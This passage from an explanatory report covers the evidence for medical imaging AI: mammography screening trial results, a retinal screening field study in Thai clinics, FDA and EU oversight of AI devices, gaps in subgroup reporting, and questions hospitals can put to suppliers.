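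*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates. The other figures in the table come from the final analysis, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

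| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. If each examination has one reading or two, this means that about 12% needed two.

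The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper limit met that standard. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

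The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Apart from chance, the difference must be cancers that AI-supported reading found earlier than usual and cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may benefit the patient, while finding the second leads to unnecessary treatment. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small and invasive, without spread to the lymph nodes, but this description doesn't show how many are of each kind.

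Other prospective studies tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as the standard two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. By the study's criterion, neither was worse than standard reading. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. A larger trial began in England in November 2026 and is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

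### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's retinal system had more problems in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) is a field study of its use in 11 clinics. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that they could not darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the first 1,838 images as ungradable. Patients without a grade were supposed to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

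Declining to grade a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but it can lead a clinic to refer more patients unnecessarily. The network wrongly flagged about 6% of the French images without referable disease. If a clinic also refers patients whose photographs can't be graded, and these make up a fifth of patients without referable disease, the share of healthy patients referred unnecessarily rises to about 25%. The AUCs that Gulshan and colleagues reported don't reflect this increase, because they covered only images clear enough to grade.

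### What a trial establishes about shortcuts

A randomised trial measures the total effect of using a model, including the effects of features that nobody has identified. Suppose the Swedish software had relied on a misleading mark and given low scores to many women with cancer. Only one radiologist would have read their mammograms, and some of the missed cancers would have appeared later as interval cancers in the trial's results, even if nobody ever found the mark.

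A good result therefore shows that screening with the software worked about as well or better for these women, on this equipment and with a radiologist reading every mammogram. It doesn't show that the software uses only signs of cancer. For a hospital under the same conditions, this result is more useful than a partial account of the features.

Averages can still hide harm to a small group. If 2% of the women had an unusual feature, each arm of the trial would have included about 1,060 of them, with seven or eight cancers. Even a serious failure in this group would barely change the overall result. Sensitivity was higher with AI support across age groups and levels of breast density, but the trial can't show whether the same is true of groups it did not compare.

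The evidence also weakens as conditions change:

- New software may score the same images differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. This update looks like an improvement, but the trial did not test it.
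- A new scanner can remove a mark that the model relied on, or add one that it has never met.
- A different mix of patients changes how often a given score means disease, even if the model ranks patients as well as before.
- Doctors may change their practice in response to the model. If radiologists started to read low-scoring mammograms less carefully, the screening programme would miss more cancers although the software was the same.

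Monitoring can detect some of these changes, but it is slow if it relies on diagnoses. A programme that screens 10,000 women a year would see about 80 cancers at the Swedish rates, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 9 percentage points. It would also have to wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear.

Tracking the model's scores can reveal a problem sooner. If 12% of examinations normally get the highest score, about 120 in 1,000 should get it, give or take 20. A count of 200 in the week after a scanner upgrade would be a clear reason to stop and investigate. A normal count is weaker evidence that the model is working, because the model can give the usual number of high scores to the wrong patients.

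### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device may have little clinical evidence behind it. FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk devices, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues.

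Researchers examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Only 34 had links to registered trials, and only three had trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed those that began after clearance. They also point out that the FDA does some monitoring that the public can't see, but a hospital can still look up a trial for very few of these products.

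The FDA encouraged developers to use representative data in its 2021 principles, and its 2025 guidance suggested that they report patients' demographics or justify missing data, according to OPEN MINDS. Reporting is still patchy. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic characteristics in the summaries of only 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found higher rates for devices authorised in 2024, with 43.5% of 168 summaries giving patients' sex and 15.5% giving race or ethnicity. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

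A study can describe its patients without showing how well the model worked for each group of them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 radiology AI products. Of these studies, 392 described the patients by age group, sex or race, but only 77 also gave results for those groups. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to do so.

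They also calculated how much an overall figure can conceal. If a model detects a share *S* of all cases and a group makes up a share *x* of them, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

*1 − (1 − S) / x*

One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and about 47% of the patients were women. If every patient it missed was a woman, its sensitivity for women would be 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the worst case is a sensitivity of zero. These figures are lower bounds rather than estimates, but published averages cannot rule them out.

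In the European Union, a CE mark shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it works equally well for every group. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Software updates raise a separate problem because they can change a device after the FDA authorises it. The FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the developer will test them. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one.

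Reporting standards make weak evidence in published studies easier to recognise. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It lists what researchers should report about their data, patients, methods and results, including differences between groups. A newer standard, STARD-AI, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to GMJ News' *New STARD-AI Guideline Sets Global Standard for Reporting AI Diagnostic Studies* (2026). A study can follow these checklists fully and still describe a poor model. Complete reporting also can't make up for missing tests, and only 173 of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed had confirmed external validation.

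### What a hospital can ask of a supplier

One of the researchers behind the review of 1,357 devices suggests asking for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and asking whether its patients resemble the hospital's own and who was excluded. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, he says that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women. That is one of only three trials, so the figure reflects the shortage of trials as much as their design.

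The table adds requests based on failures in real models.

| Request | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The trial's registration number, main outcome and software version | Evidence about accuracy alone, or about a version no longer on sale |
| Results from each hospital and scanner separately, with the number of ill patients | A model that recognises where an image came from |
| Results for patients who had not yet been treated | A model that detects chest drains or a surgeon's ink |
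| Results by age, sex and race, with numbers | A good average that hides a badly served group |
| A comparison with a simple prediction from facts that doctors already have | A model that adds little, like some of the biomarker networks that Dawood and colleagues tested |
| The share of images that the software rejected, and what happened to those patients | Unnecessary referrals, as in Thailand |
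| Predicted risks beside the observed rates of disease | Scores that are too high or too low for the hospital's patients |
| Advance notice of updates, with test results for each | A change in behaviour that nobody at the hospital expected |

A supplier can't answer every question about a hospital it has never worked with, but the hospital can answer some itself by running the software on its own patients for a while without showing doctors the results. By the method Walston and colleagues used for tuberculosis, measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 patients with the disease. If one patient in ten has it, the hospital would need about 1,400 patients in total, and about 1,400 more for each additional group it wants to check separately.
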